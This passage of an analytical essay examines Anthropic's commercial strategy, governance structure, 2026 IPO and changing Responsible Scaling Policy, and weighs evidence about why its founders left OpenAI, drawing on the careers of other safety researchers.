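Anthropic released its Claude chatbot to consumers in July 2023, but Amodei had chosen to sell mainly to businesses. He told Big Technology that this gave the company a better incentive to improve its models. A drug company would care whether a model understands biochemistry at graduate level, he said, while a chatbot user might not. Sales were running at nearly $4.5 billion a year by July 2025, with most coming through the API.

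They then grew much faster. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* reports that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, about a fourteenfold increase. In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Existing shareholders supplied less than 3% of the shares, according to figures from Anthropic (2026), so nearly all the money went to the company.

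Anthropic's founders now face a much larger version of the funding problem they saw at OpenAI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In 2018 OpenAI's leaders had estimated that developing AGI would take $10 billion, and the search for that kind of money led them to Microsoft and then to selling GPT-3.

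### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had seen an investor gain a veto at OpenAI and had reportedly complained that Altman made decisions before consulting anyone. Anthropic's structure does more to prevent an investor veto than to make leaders consult others before deciding.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation that has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold a class of shares with no votes except where the law requires them. These shares don't give them the approval rights that Microsoft had over OpenAI's mergers and changes of structure, but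 they may still have influence through contracts or because Anthropic needs their computers.

Through a jointly owned company, the seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left, but thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

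A head of research at Anthropic might think the company is about to release a model too soon, while the chief executive disagrees. In 2020 Amodei wanted to take such matters directly to OpenAI's board, whose chairman, Brockman, was also a senior executive. Anthropic's board is chaired by Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The researcher could hope that the directors elected by the Trust, who are the majority, would listen. But OpenAI's nonprofit board also had a majority without a financial stake, and that did not reassure the people who left.

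This arrangement gives some support to the power-and-credit explanation, since people who leave a company to gain control would probably set up their own this way. The founders could answer that outside shareholders would otherwise push them to put profit ahead of safety. Founders of technology companies often keep control for more ordinary reasons, so the voting shares alone are weak evidence of why these seven left OpenAI.

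### The promise to hold back

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the policy, as in the Charter, a company promised to give up a competitive advantage for the sake of safety.

Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February 2026, saying it had learned about the old version's shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reports that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a new model just because it didn't yet know how to make that model safe. She gives this as an example of competitive pressure.

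Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, provides for risk reports, outside reviews of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors. OpenAI did not offer outside review when it launched the API. But Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can rewrite it again.

Amodei has since asked for more restraint than he did in 2020, when he reportedly wanted OpenAI to delay releasing its models but not building them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must also improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he lists developers' willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" as one factor in how dangerous AI will be, though he adds that they might also be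 "required" to do so.

According to Mowshowitz, however, it is clear from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He also reads it as describing a plan to use AI to build better AI, which the company says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. The two positions are consistent if Amodei believes that one company's pause would only give others the lead. OpenAI's leaders could have defended the 2020 launch with almost the same argument, that a rival would soon release a similar model.

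### Consistent founders or changed ones

On a sympathetic reading, the founders never objected to selling models, only to how OpenAI sold them and who was in charge. Anthropic named deployment as a goal in its first funding announcement, in May 2021, when it faced too little competition to explain the choice. It held Claude back while a release might have started a race and sold it after the race had begun. It also gave its business partners no votes. Amodei later stressed honesty and denied objecting to commerce, which fits this reading.

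Critics can reply that competition changed Anthropic's founders. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, "which he did not". Schmidt had expected an interesting research laboratory and now called Anthropic a normal company. Anthropic had tried to stay under 150 employees, but after its chatbot became popular in 2023, it was soon hiring more people in a day than it had employed in its first year.

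Each reading seems partly right. The founders were willing to sell models from the beginning, so competition can't have created that willingness. But they were also once willing to hold back on their own, as they did with Claude in 2022 and planned to do in 2023, and by 2026 they had largely given that up.

Neither reading reveals much about why they left OpenAI. Later conduct is useful evidence of a motive only if people with a different motive would probably have acted differently:

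new odds of motive A over motive B = old odds × (chance of the conduct under A ÷ chance of the conduct under B)

If founders who left OpenAI because they wanted to delay GPT-3 were twice as likely to hold Claude back in 2022 as founders who left to get away from Altman, then the delay of Claude doubles the odds of the first motive over the second. Selling Claude in 2023 hardly changes those odds, because rivals were already competing openly and founders with either motive needed revenue. The factor of two is only a guess, and someone who thinks Anthropic wasn't ready to launch in 2022 would put it closer to one.

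People also change, and the seven founders may not have shared a motive when they left OpenAI. The founder who had wanted a nonprofit devoted to safety research ended up at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but that doesn't make his reasons for leaving less sincere.

In early 2026, after OpenAI had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a private message that leaked. Goldman quotes him as calling OpenAI's public statements "mendacious" and some of Altman's comments "gaslighting". People around him say he also used the word "gaslighting" in 2020. The message fits the governance explanation because he was attacking Altman's honesty. But he wrote it during a fight over military contracts, more than five years after leaving OpenAI, so it is better evidence that the distrust lasted than of how it began.

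### Safety researchers who went elsewhere

Many others at OpenAI who worried about safety made different choices from Anthropic's founders. Irving had left for DeepMind before GPT-3 existed. Christiano resigned in the same winter as the founders but did not join them. He later became one of Anthropic's trustees, which suggests some confidence in the company's aims, though perhaps not enough to want to build large models with it.

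Several specialists on misuse stayed at OpenAI. Eight people wrote its 2022 review of the API, including Miles Brundage, who had worked on the staged release of GPT-2, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had studied bias in GPT-3. They knew the API's dangers well and were still working to reduce them almost two years after the launch. They may have disliked the launch's timing but thought they could do more good by staying. But if the launch had been intolerable to anyone who took misuse seriously, they would probably have left.

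Jack Clark gave feedback on the review about a year after leaving to help found Anthropic. He evidently didn't feel he had to avoid all involvement with the API or refuse to help his former colleagues.

Jan Leike's career is the most informative. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, when the API was already on sale and the founders of Anthropic had just left. In the 2022 review, he and his co-authors argued that deployment had taught the company more about safety than research alone could have. In mid-2024 he left for Anthropic and wrote that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman reports. According to the safety-priority explanation, the people who left in 2020 had the same complaint. But Leike made it after more than three years at OpenAI, which had become far more commercial by then, so the problem may have been much smaller when they left. The sale of GPT-3 can't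 have driven him out, since he knew about it when he joined.
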